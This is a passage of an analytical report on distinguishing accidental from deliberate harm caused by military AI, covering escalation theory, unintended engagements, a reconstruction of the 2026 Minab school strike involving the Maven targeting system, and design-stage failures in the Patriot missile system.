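# Accidental and deliberate harm from military AI: how to tell them apart and judge the risk of escalation

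## Intent, capability and accident in threat assessment

Threat assessment means judging which states or armed groups could harm a country and how likely they are to try. Military staffs and intelligence services do it in peacetime to plan and in a crisis to decide how to respond. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it harder to judge whether harm was intended, because software now helps to choose targets, steers weapons and sorts warnings of attack, and its failures can look from outside exactly like deliberate acts. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may go to war over a software fault, and the opposite mistake leaves a real attacker free to try again.

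A hypothetical case shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Two states, A and B, dispute a strait. One night an armed uncrewed boat belonging to A sinks a patrol vessel belonging to B, and eleven sailors drown. Divers find a hole at the waterline, fragments of a warhead that only A makes, and a radio log that breaks off at 02:14.

Those facts fit at least four explanations, each of which would leave the same hole, the same fragments and the same silence after 02:14. A's naval command may have ordered the sinking. The boat may have attacked without orders because an update to its recognition software led it to classify the patrol vessel as one of the old hulks that A's navy uses for gunnery practice. The patrol vessel may have radioed that it would not open fire, and a supervisor ashore may have released the weapon because machine translation dropped the "not".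 Or A's command may have given the boat permission to fire on anything within a mile, sure that B's vessels would keep their distance as they had all year.

An assessor in A can examine orders and software logs and interview colleagues, while an assessor in B has only the wreck, some intercepted radio traffic and A's past behaviour, and must give ministers an answer by morning. Both need the same few terms. *Intent* is what the people who ordered, authorised or delegated an action wanted it to do. The boat has no intent in this sense, though its instructions may be evidence of someone's intent. *Capability* is what a system or force can do in field conditions when people use it as intended. *Accident risk* is the chance that a system, or the people using it, will cause harm that nobody in command wanted.

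### Threat as capability times intent

Defence analysts have long worked with an adage in which threat is the product of capability and intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who gave it this form:

*threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Singer was writing about disarmament, and proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. His formula multiplies capability by intent, so the threat falls to zero if either does. A state can therefore stop fearing a rival that has lost its weapons or the wish to use them. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended in the second way, with the fall of the Soviet Union.

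Now suppose B knows for certain that A has no wish to attack. Estimated intent is zero, so the threat is zero by Singer's formula. But A keeps 200 armed boats in the strait, and each has, say, a one in 10,000 chance per day of firing on something it should not. That comes to 200 × 365 / 10,000, or about seven unwanted attacks a year.

The formula's treatment of capability also fits accidents poorly. Under the formula, a weapon that works better is more threatening. With accidents, a weapon that works badly is often the greater worry, because poor sensors and brittle software make it more likely to hit the wrong target. The reversal is only partial, since a bigger warhead makes both deliberate and accidental harm worse. An analyst who learns that A's boats are unreliable would lower the threat rating, even though B's crews would have more reason to stay out of their way.

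Worse, the formula relies on estimates of only two factors, so B's analysts have to count the sinking as evidence either that A is able to sink ships or that A wants to. Either way, they raise their estimate of the threat, and an accident makes A look more hostile.

Singer was writing about how states perceive each other's armaments, and his formula works for a country judging how much to fear a hostile army. Greenhough likens it to the standard measure of risk, the probability of an event times its impact, and treats threat and risk as interchangeable. That seems right for planned attacks but wrong for accidents, because an event can have some probability even if nobody intends it. An assessor does better to estimate separately the harm a rival might choose to do and the harm that might happen without anyone intending it, and to decide which estimate each new piece of evidence affects.

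### What was meant: deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Governments fear that an incident short of war, such as the sinking of one patrol vessel, could lead to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The usual way of classifying escalation comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote for the US Air Force after a series of war games in which conflicts had run out of control, in one case surprising both players and controllers.

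*Deliberate escalation* occurs when an actor takes an action knowing that it crosses a line and intending it to. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy. The escalation itself was, if anything, a drawback, but Germany went ahead knowing that it risked driving angry neutral states to Britain's side.

In *inadvertent escalation*, a state acts deliberately but does not realise that the other side will see a line crossed. The standard case is Korea in 1950. United Nations forces had expelled the North Korean invaders from the South and pushed on into the North. Officials considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the possibility, but it did, and two more years of attrition followed. According to the RAND monograph, later work on Chinese records suggests that the line was the 38th parallel. Historians had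 long assumed that the provocation came much further north, with the advance towards the Yalu river on the Chinese border. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had failed to understand.

*Accidental escalation* results from an event that the responsible command did not intend. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities. The replies to the mistake were deliberate, and such mixed sequences are common. RAND presents the three mechanisms as ideal types that real events often combine.

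"Accidental" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. RAND counts the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003 as accidental escalation, although the guards clearly acted deliberately. The test is whether the responsible command intended the harm, and national leaders had not intended the abuse. In the strait, a supervisor ashore who fires because of a mistranslated message may therefore cause an accident in this sense, even though a human chose to release the weapon. Legal fault has more gradations, and a commander who never wanted the harm may still be legally responsible for it.

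Distinguishing deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation matters because the remedies differ. Threats of punishment can deter deliberate escalation, as can defences that would make it pointless. They do nothing to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the side responsible does not know it is crossing a line. Each side can help by making its lines clear beforehand, but this is hard because announcing a line can mean admitting a weakness. In the 1980s the American political scientist Barry Posen warned that a conventional war in Europe might leave Moscow fearing a nuclear first strike, something Soviet leaders could hardly have said themselves. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training, and clear rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. These remedies can also conflict. Keeping forces ready to fire at a moment's notice may deter an attack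 but make an accident more likely, while reassurance meant to prevent a misreading can look like a reluctance to fight.

Even with proof that A ordered the sinking, B would still need to find out what response A expected. A's commanders may have wanted a crisis, or they may equally have thought that B would dismiss the loss as one more skirmish in a strait where both sides had lost boats before.

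Accidents seem only to escalate conflicts. The RAND monograph treats accidental de-escalation as essentially unheard of. A possible exception appears in a footnote to Robert Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation, which probably helped persuade Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. Even then, the harassment first raised the danger, and tensions eased only because it frightened the Soviet side.

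### What went wrong: three kinds of error

The escalation types classify events by what the people in command intended. Separate terms describe what went wrong, if anything did.

*Misidentification* is mistaking one person, object or event for another, such as a school for a military site or a patrol vessel for a practice hulk. *Miscommunication* occurs when a message or signal is lost, distorted or misread, within one side or between sides. *Miscalculation* is a deliberate action based on a wrong estimate of the other side's aims, strength or likely response. People often use "miscalculation" for all three, which obscures the fact that they need different remedies. A better camera might prevent a misidentification, but it would not help a government that had misjudged its rival's resolve.

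Misidentification and miscalculation can each lead to any type of escalation, including accidental and inadvertent, as versions of the incident in the strait show.

| What went wrong | Accidental: A's command did not intend the event | Inadvertent: it intended the act and did not see the line | Deliberate: it meant to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Software classifies the patrol vessel as a practice hulk, and the boat sinks it | Command takes the vessel for a trawler and has the boat jostle it; B sees an assault on its navy | Command takes an engine explosion on its own ship for B's torpedo, and orders the sinking in reprisal |
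| Miscommunication | Machine translation drops a "not", and a supervisor ashore opens fire | Command announces a closed zone on a channel that B does not monitor, then enforces it | B's offer to withdraw arrives as a refusal, and command orders the sinking |
| Miscalculation | Command allows the boat to fire on anything close, sure that B will stay away | Command orders the sinking and expects B to treat it as one more skirmish | Command orders the sinking and expects B to back down; B retaliates |

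The table has no row for an attack by people who had made no mistakes. The permission to fire on anything close also does not fit well in the accidental column, because someone accepted a fair chance of that sinking even though nobody wanted it.

The combination of misidentification and deliberate escalation is the easiest to overlook. In a famous case from August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against attacks that never took place, two days after a real attack by North Vietnamese patrol boats. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response, and within days Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in defence of South Vietnam. RAND suggests adding the episode to the list of accidental escalations. That label fits the destroyers' mistake better than it fits the bombing, which Washington ordered deliberately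 in response to an attack that had not happened.

Errors about what the other side believes are harder to picture than errors about ships. Game theorists call beliefs about beliefs, such as B's view of A's view of B, "higher-order". The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat errors in these beliefs separately in their models of conflict, as "misunderstanding", and find that they can lead to conflict and drive its course. Even if neither side in the strait wishes the other harm, A's command may still shoot first because it thinks that B expects an attack. In this report's terms, that is a miscalculation, though a miscommunication may well have caused it.

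### The kinds of military AI

AI could enter the story of the patrol vessel at several points, and what counts as evidence of intent depends on which.

A *decision-support system* analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which people then accept or reject. Analysts can examine a human decision for each strike, but it is hard to know how much thought went into it. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Analysts therefore have to look for intent in the decision to activate the weapon and in the limits that people set on where, when and against what it could fire.

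The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes arrangements that fall between these. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses the target and the weapon does the rest, as with some guided missiles. With a human-supervised weapon, the weapon picks the target while an operator watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse such categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons. B has a more basic problem, because a torpedo does the same damage whether a person or software aimed it.

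*Early-warning systems* combine data from radar, satellites and other sensors to report a possible attack. A false alarm causes harm when people act on it, and they may do so deliberately, as the United States did after a mistaken report of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964. *Language models*, the programs behind chatbots, can translate intercepted messages for analysts, summarise reports and draft assessments. Their mistakes, such as a missing "not", appear in fluent text and may pass through several offices before anyone compares them with the original.

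American plans show how far these kinds already overlap. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to help commanders with battle management and targeting. It also describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April but did not publish. A human now initiates each action, but the revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Officials maintain that a human stays in the loop for every critical decision today.

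### Unintended engagements

The US armed forces call these accidents *unintended engagements*. The term comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how they design, test and use autonomous weapons. In substance, it means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It also covers damage to bystanders and their property beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. No replacement appears to have come out, so the 2023 wording is the one to use.

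The definition depends on what people intended, and the directive's safety rules follow from that. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. By this standard, the sinking of the "practice hulk" is an unintended engagement. The sinking after the mistranslated message probably is too, although an operator did aim at that vessel and a lawyer could dispute the classification.

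An unintended engagement need not lead to escalation, since the state that was hit might accept an apology. Inadvertent escalation usually involves no unintended engagement, because the weapon hits what its commander wanted to hit. A navy could therefore eliminate unintended engagements and still end up in a war it did not intend.

Someone else may also have intended an event that the commander did not. When the directive first appeared in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists published the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which included human error, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. This adds a fifth scenario to the four in the strait, in which a third state hacks A's boat and uses it to start a fight between A and B.

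The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons leaves out much military AI, because it does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets would seem to belong to the last group, even when every recommendation leads to a strike. To close this gap, a CSIS paper argues for treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. The case is strong for threat assessors, because a fatal error may arise in that software even when the missile works correctly.

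### Harm from the structure of a competition

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that sorting harms into misuse and accidents leaves out a third source, which they called structure. By this they meant the way a technology changes the situation in which people and states make choices. The categories of misuse and accident direct attention to the immediate cause of harm, either a person who abused the system or a system that failed, but earlier causes may matter more.

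In the strait example, A buys fast uncrewed boats because B has them. B's boats can now reach A's in forty seconds, so A cuts the time a supervisor has to approve a shot. B does the same. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but together they leave two fleets within range of each other with almost no time for anyone to notice a mistake. When a vessel is sunk, investigators will find a fault or an order, but they could have predicted a sinking from these conditions without knowing which would cause it.

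The RAND monograph contains an older version of the idea. Weapons that frighten a rival but are hard to defend tempt the rival to strike them early, and the monograph gives American satellites as an example of this "structural instability". It also treats as almost axiomatic that people, rather than weapons, cause escalation, though it grants that faster and longer-range forces cross escalation thresholds sooner. Autonomous weapons weaken this claim somewhat, because people still decide to deploy them but may not choose the particular shot that crosses a threshold.

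There is some evidence that competition is pushing in this direction. The revised US targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons why American forces may have to "adopt completely autonomous systems". Senior defence officials have likewise said that the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Officials who want money and authority have good reason to point to rivals, so their statements show that the argument is influential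 in Washington without showing that competition leaves the United States no choice.

It is harder to say whether haste is already raising the risk of accidents. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on six of the ten reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and a careful team should find risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a navy that does not monitor a system may discover a fault only after it has wrecked a ship.

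B cannot learn from a structural explanation whether A meant to sink the vessel. Such an explanation can also become an excuse, because almost any decision looks forced if you trace its causes back far enough, but somebody in A still signed the order that cut the approval time. The explanation does change the list of things worth fixing. If A dismisses the supervisor and corrects the translation software but the two fleets stay forty seconds apart, the next vessel will be in nearly as much danger as the last.

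## Finding where an error entered the chain of decisions

Before assessors ask whether anyone intended a harm, they have to establish which people and systems handled the information behind it, in what order, and at what point that information became inaccurate. People who start from a motive tend to interpret later facts to fit it. If two missiles accurately hit a primary school, the strike looks the same whether the attackers meant to kill children or everyone involved believed the building was a naval barracks.

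### The records that each stage leaves

When people plan a strike with software, information passes through roughly eight stages, and each ought to leave a record.

| Stage | Record it should leave | What assessors cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Images, intercepts and reports, with dates and places | Whether the truth was available to anyone |
| Database | Entries, with a history of who changed them and when | Whether an entry was always wrong or went out of date |
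| Model | The version in use, its inputs and its outputs | Whether the software made the mistake or passed it on |
| Interface | A copy of what the screen displayed | What the user actually saw |
| Operator | Searches, clicks and times | Whether the user thought about the target or waved it through |
| Reviewer | Sign-offs, objections, legal opinions | Whether anyone had doubts |
| Commander | Orders, approved target lists, stated aims | What the people in charge wanted |
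| Weapon | Programmed coordinates, flight data, fragments | Whether the weapon missed or hit the wrong place accurately |

A rival's assessors can seldom trace an error much further back than the strike itself, because wreckage is poor evidence of earlier mistakes. If a missile landed where someone aimed it, any error came earlier, and the other side controls the records that would show it. More accurate weapons make this problem worse, because as fewer missiles go astray, a larger share of accidents begin with a wrong belief about the target.

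The middle rows are hard to fill even for insiders. A name and a time next to a target prove that a reviewer approved it, but they don't show whether the reviewer's screen displayed the date of the satellite picture. The software also changes from month to month, so nobody can rerun it on the same inputs unless someone kept the version used that day.

Assessors are tempted to fill a gap in the records with what they already suspected. Suppose that, in the dispute over the strait, B's analysts learn that A has no log of why its boat fired. Someone may have wiped the log, or the boat may never have kept one. The analysts can check whether A's other boats keep such logs on quiet patrols. If they do, the missing log is suspicious. Otherwise, it is evidence of careless engineering and rules out none of B's explanations for the sinking.

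### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel launched their war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September. It draws on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who described an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision.

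Sources still disagree on how many people died. According to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. In late November ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gave the same numbers for pupils and staff but counted nine parents. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In March Military Times had attributed a toll of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, while ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported 168 students and 14 teachers, a total of 182. An Iranian embassy post from the same month, which NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) quoted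 in November, gave 168 children. The number 168 seems to have changed from a count of all the dead to a count of the children. The prosecutor's figure is later and itemised, so it is probably more accurate, though nobody has explained the gap between its 120 children and Bloomberg's 123.

The source data were good. The school had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military and politics. Military Times reports that, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall went up between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and posted on social media.

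The error lay in an outdated database entry. American intelligence had classified the site as military years before. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it, but in a tool not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies that database as MIDB, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

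The error is therefore hard to date. The entry for a compound in Minab was correct until the compound's use changed, and as far as anyone has reported, nobody entered false information. The entry stayed wrong because the one person known to have noticed had no way to reach the people who chose targets.

Outdated imagery explains less of the error than early reports implied. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. It would then date from about 2019, when the wall and the playground were already in place. If the figure is right, the planners' images already showed a school, and either nobody looked at them closely or the "military" label was given more weight than the images.

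### What the Maven Smart System does

The site went from the database into the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and presents them to commanders and their staff in one place. Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described how users plan strikes in it by clicking, dragging and dropping. Maven is a decision-support system because it can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions.

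Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside Maven, but reports differ widely on how much responsibility it has there. According to Albergotti, it scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports traces the Minab recommendation to Claude.

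In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and more than 1,000 targets were attacked within 24 hours. Planners had made the Revolutionary Guard's naval arm a high priority. The Minab site was still labeled as military when it was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

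The officials told Bloomberg that some people at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that military users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract defines it.

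After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function much like the one those users had imagined. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. So the check was feasible, and before February some of the staff thought they already had it. They might have been safer knowing that Maven lacked it, since people who expect software to catch inconsistencies have less reason to look for them. The update also complicates any reconstruction, because running the Minab file through today's Maven would not show what the staff saw in February.

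In its report on Minab, Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures matter when the system has to identify something like a camouflaged tank, but they have little bearing on a fixed building that was already labeled when it was entered into the system.

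### The checks that came after the software

The site still had to pass human review. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said that it was probably on a list that Centcom has kept for decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they would normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab.

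It is also unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official cited by The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this check on the first day of a campaign. For an assessor, the uncertainty about vetting is the most frustrating gap in the published account. Either someone decided to skip it, or the process failed with its safeguards in use, in which case other targets that passed through it are suspect too.

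Civilian-harm teams map the civilians around a target and work out less dangerous ways to strike it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, cutting the staff of several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, which officials blamed partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to keep civilian-harm staff out of planning. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine.

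The workload gives some idea of what the cuts meant. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the job would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks for one person and two long days for a team of ten. Ten minutes would have been long enough to find the school's website, but nobody knows whether a team of ten would have noticed the school, and the officials themselves said it was unclear.

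### American statements and the missing report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, but in public the administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. By 12 March, according to ARY News, the New York Times had reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that Centcom had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

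President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack, then said he was "willing to live" with whatever the investigation found, and by July was suggesting that images of the attack might be "AI generated", according to The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026). On 14 July he told Fox News that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In testimony to the House of Representatives two months earlier, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, had linked the damage to an American strike. In the first days the people speaking in public may not have known what some Pentagon staff knew, but that had stopped being an excuse long before July.

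The inquiry began in March on the orders of Cooper, the commander whose forces carried out the strike. Lawmakers demanded its findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. The Straits Times reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff of plans to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

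The report is still unpublished after the elections. On 27 November ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had not disclosed its conclusions and that Washington had not acknowledged responsibility. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the report within 30 days of completion. Officials have said since September that the work is all but complete, but the Pentagon formally said in October that it was continuing, and on that account the 30 days would not have begun. The bill faces an uncertain future in the outgoing Congress, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

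More has become known about the Army's inquiry into another strike from the same days, an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army has not published that report either, but it briefed bereaved families in mid-November, and CBS News obtained a heavily redacted copy of nearly 400 pages (*Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). The US government has given families in Minab nothing comparable.

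Washington's silence is weak evidence of a crime because governments also hide embarrassing accidents, though Iran's analysts may take it as proof. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments hide their findings after 90% of deliberate attacks on civilians and 80% of accidents. An analyst who had put the chance that Washington meant to hit a school at 20% should raise it to only about 22% on learning that it had hidden the report. The secrecy does more harm by keeping analysts from seeing records that could change the estimate much more, such as the approved target list and the site description that commanders saw.

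### Was it the AI?

In March, Albergotti reported that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. According to the report, AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. But in September, officials blamed an overreliance on AI, among other things.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both trace the false label to human analysts and an uncorrected file. They differ on AI's role in what followed. Albergotti wrote that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, which would mean it played little part in a strike on a fixed compound. The September officials said that Maven was central to the process and that staff had relied on it too heavily. Their version deserves more weight because they had worked on the inquiry, while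 Albergotti's sources were former officials and people who knew aspects of the campaign. But all of these sources are anonymous, and overreliance is a judgement about other people's state of mind, which would need support from interviews or from records of how long staff spent on each target.

The question "Was it the AI?" combines several questions that have different answers. The software did not create the false label, but it appears to have proposed the site as a target for the first day. It may also have led people to check less, as the officials say, a pattern known as automation bias. The software did not catch the mistake either, although in Palantir's view doing so was not one of its functions before February.

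It is harder to say whether the school would still be standing without Maven. Planners working by hand would have started from the same database, and American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But a slower process might have left the site off the first day's list, or given someone time to look at the playground. The answer depends on whether the alternative to using Maven was a smaller attack or having many tired people process the same 1,000 targets.

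A former CIA director told a conference that a human had made the decision at Minab, "helped by AI with targeting". NDTV presented this as a rejection of the reports about overreliance, but his remark was only about who approved the strike. Iran has publicly named two officers of the destroyer USS Spruance, at the other end of the chain, as the culprits. If the September account is right, the ship's officers received coordinates for a naval facility and probably had less chance than almost anyone else involved to discover the school.

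On the evidence so far, the Minab strike was a misidentification, in which the command meant to destroy the building but did not know it was a school. The officials who gave this account were contradicting their own president, and outsiders can check parts of it, including the shared compound and the wall. An Iranian analyst could still fairly object that it is the most convenient admission for Washington. Misidentification does not settle blame, and in September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence.

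### Errors that begin in the design

A reconstruction that begins with the satellite picture and ends with the missile may start too late to find the original error. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what software to build. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made in the concept stage.

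On this argument, the trouble comes from the way armed forces buy software. In the waterfall model, officials write requirements, and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system in that order. Soldiers and sailors try it only near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much, so they may be left with a confusing interface. Developers who have never watched a crew at work may also overlook hazards that any user could have pointed out. Even hazards that testers find may remain because it is too late to remove them.

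The Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down, provides examples of each. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, recalled an early interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it because the money had already been spent. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The computer's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running so long without a restart.

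Ding's main Patriot case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. These three incidents made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

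The shared weakness was the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones. It had performed poorly in training, and pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Testers had also found that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote that it was puzzled by the lack of a robust fix for the identification problem. Ding traces the problem to 1985, when the manufacturer Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software and developed it by the waterfall method.

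Two older theories would explain the shootdowns differently. According to normal-accident theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one fault sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires central control, and no organisation can fully provide both. The theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown well. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", the paths of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Few people would have predicted this, but ghost tracks played no part in the Tornado and F-16 incidents.

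High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied organisations such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines, which run dangerous equipment with very few accidents, and credited habits such as deferring to experienced operators and learning from failures. The Patriot crews fell short of this standard because they were inexperienced and trusted the automated output too much, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that better crews would have helped much. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the identification equipment gave them little basis for overruling the computer. An Army project that began by examining Patriot operators' alertness ended with a warning against blaming them too much.

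Ding's evidence is limited. All four cases are American and three are accidents, so we cannot tell from them how often waterfall software works safely for decades. The fourth is a success, an airlift-planning program that its developers could fix within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But Ding grants that one mission proves little about years of use. The theory is most convincing where a fault was known, had little to do with complexity, and training could not have overcome it. The identification problem roughly meets those conditions, though training that covered the known faults might have given the Tornado's crew a slightly better chance.

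Official inquiries rarely go back this far. According to Ding, the operators who usually staff them prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page report on the American shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. If the Pentagon's report on Minab appears, it will be worth checking for the same omission.

Minab only partly fits Ding's theory. It involved failures of acquisition, including the analyst's unconnected tool, the late replacement for the old database, and the gap between what the staff expected of Maven and what Palantir had agreed to build. But developers and users did not obviously lack contact. Palantir had people inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, some of them former senior officers, and the misunderstanding still persisted. Normal-accident theory explains the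 hurry but does not easily explain the 2019 note, which had no effect because the systems were not connected. High-reliability theory may fit best, since an analyst had spotted the change and the organisation had no way of acting on it.

Where an error began also affects how far an assessor should expect it to spread. A badly trained Patriot crew endangers nearby aircraft, but a flaw in the identification software endangers aircraft wherever the Army deploys the system.

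## Telling misidentification, miscommunication and miscalculation apart

Once assessors have found where the information went wrong, they still have to decide whether the mistake was a misidentification, a miscommunication or a miscalculation.

### A test for each error

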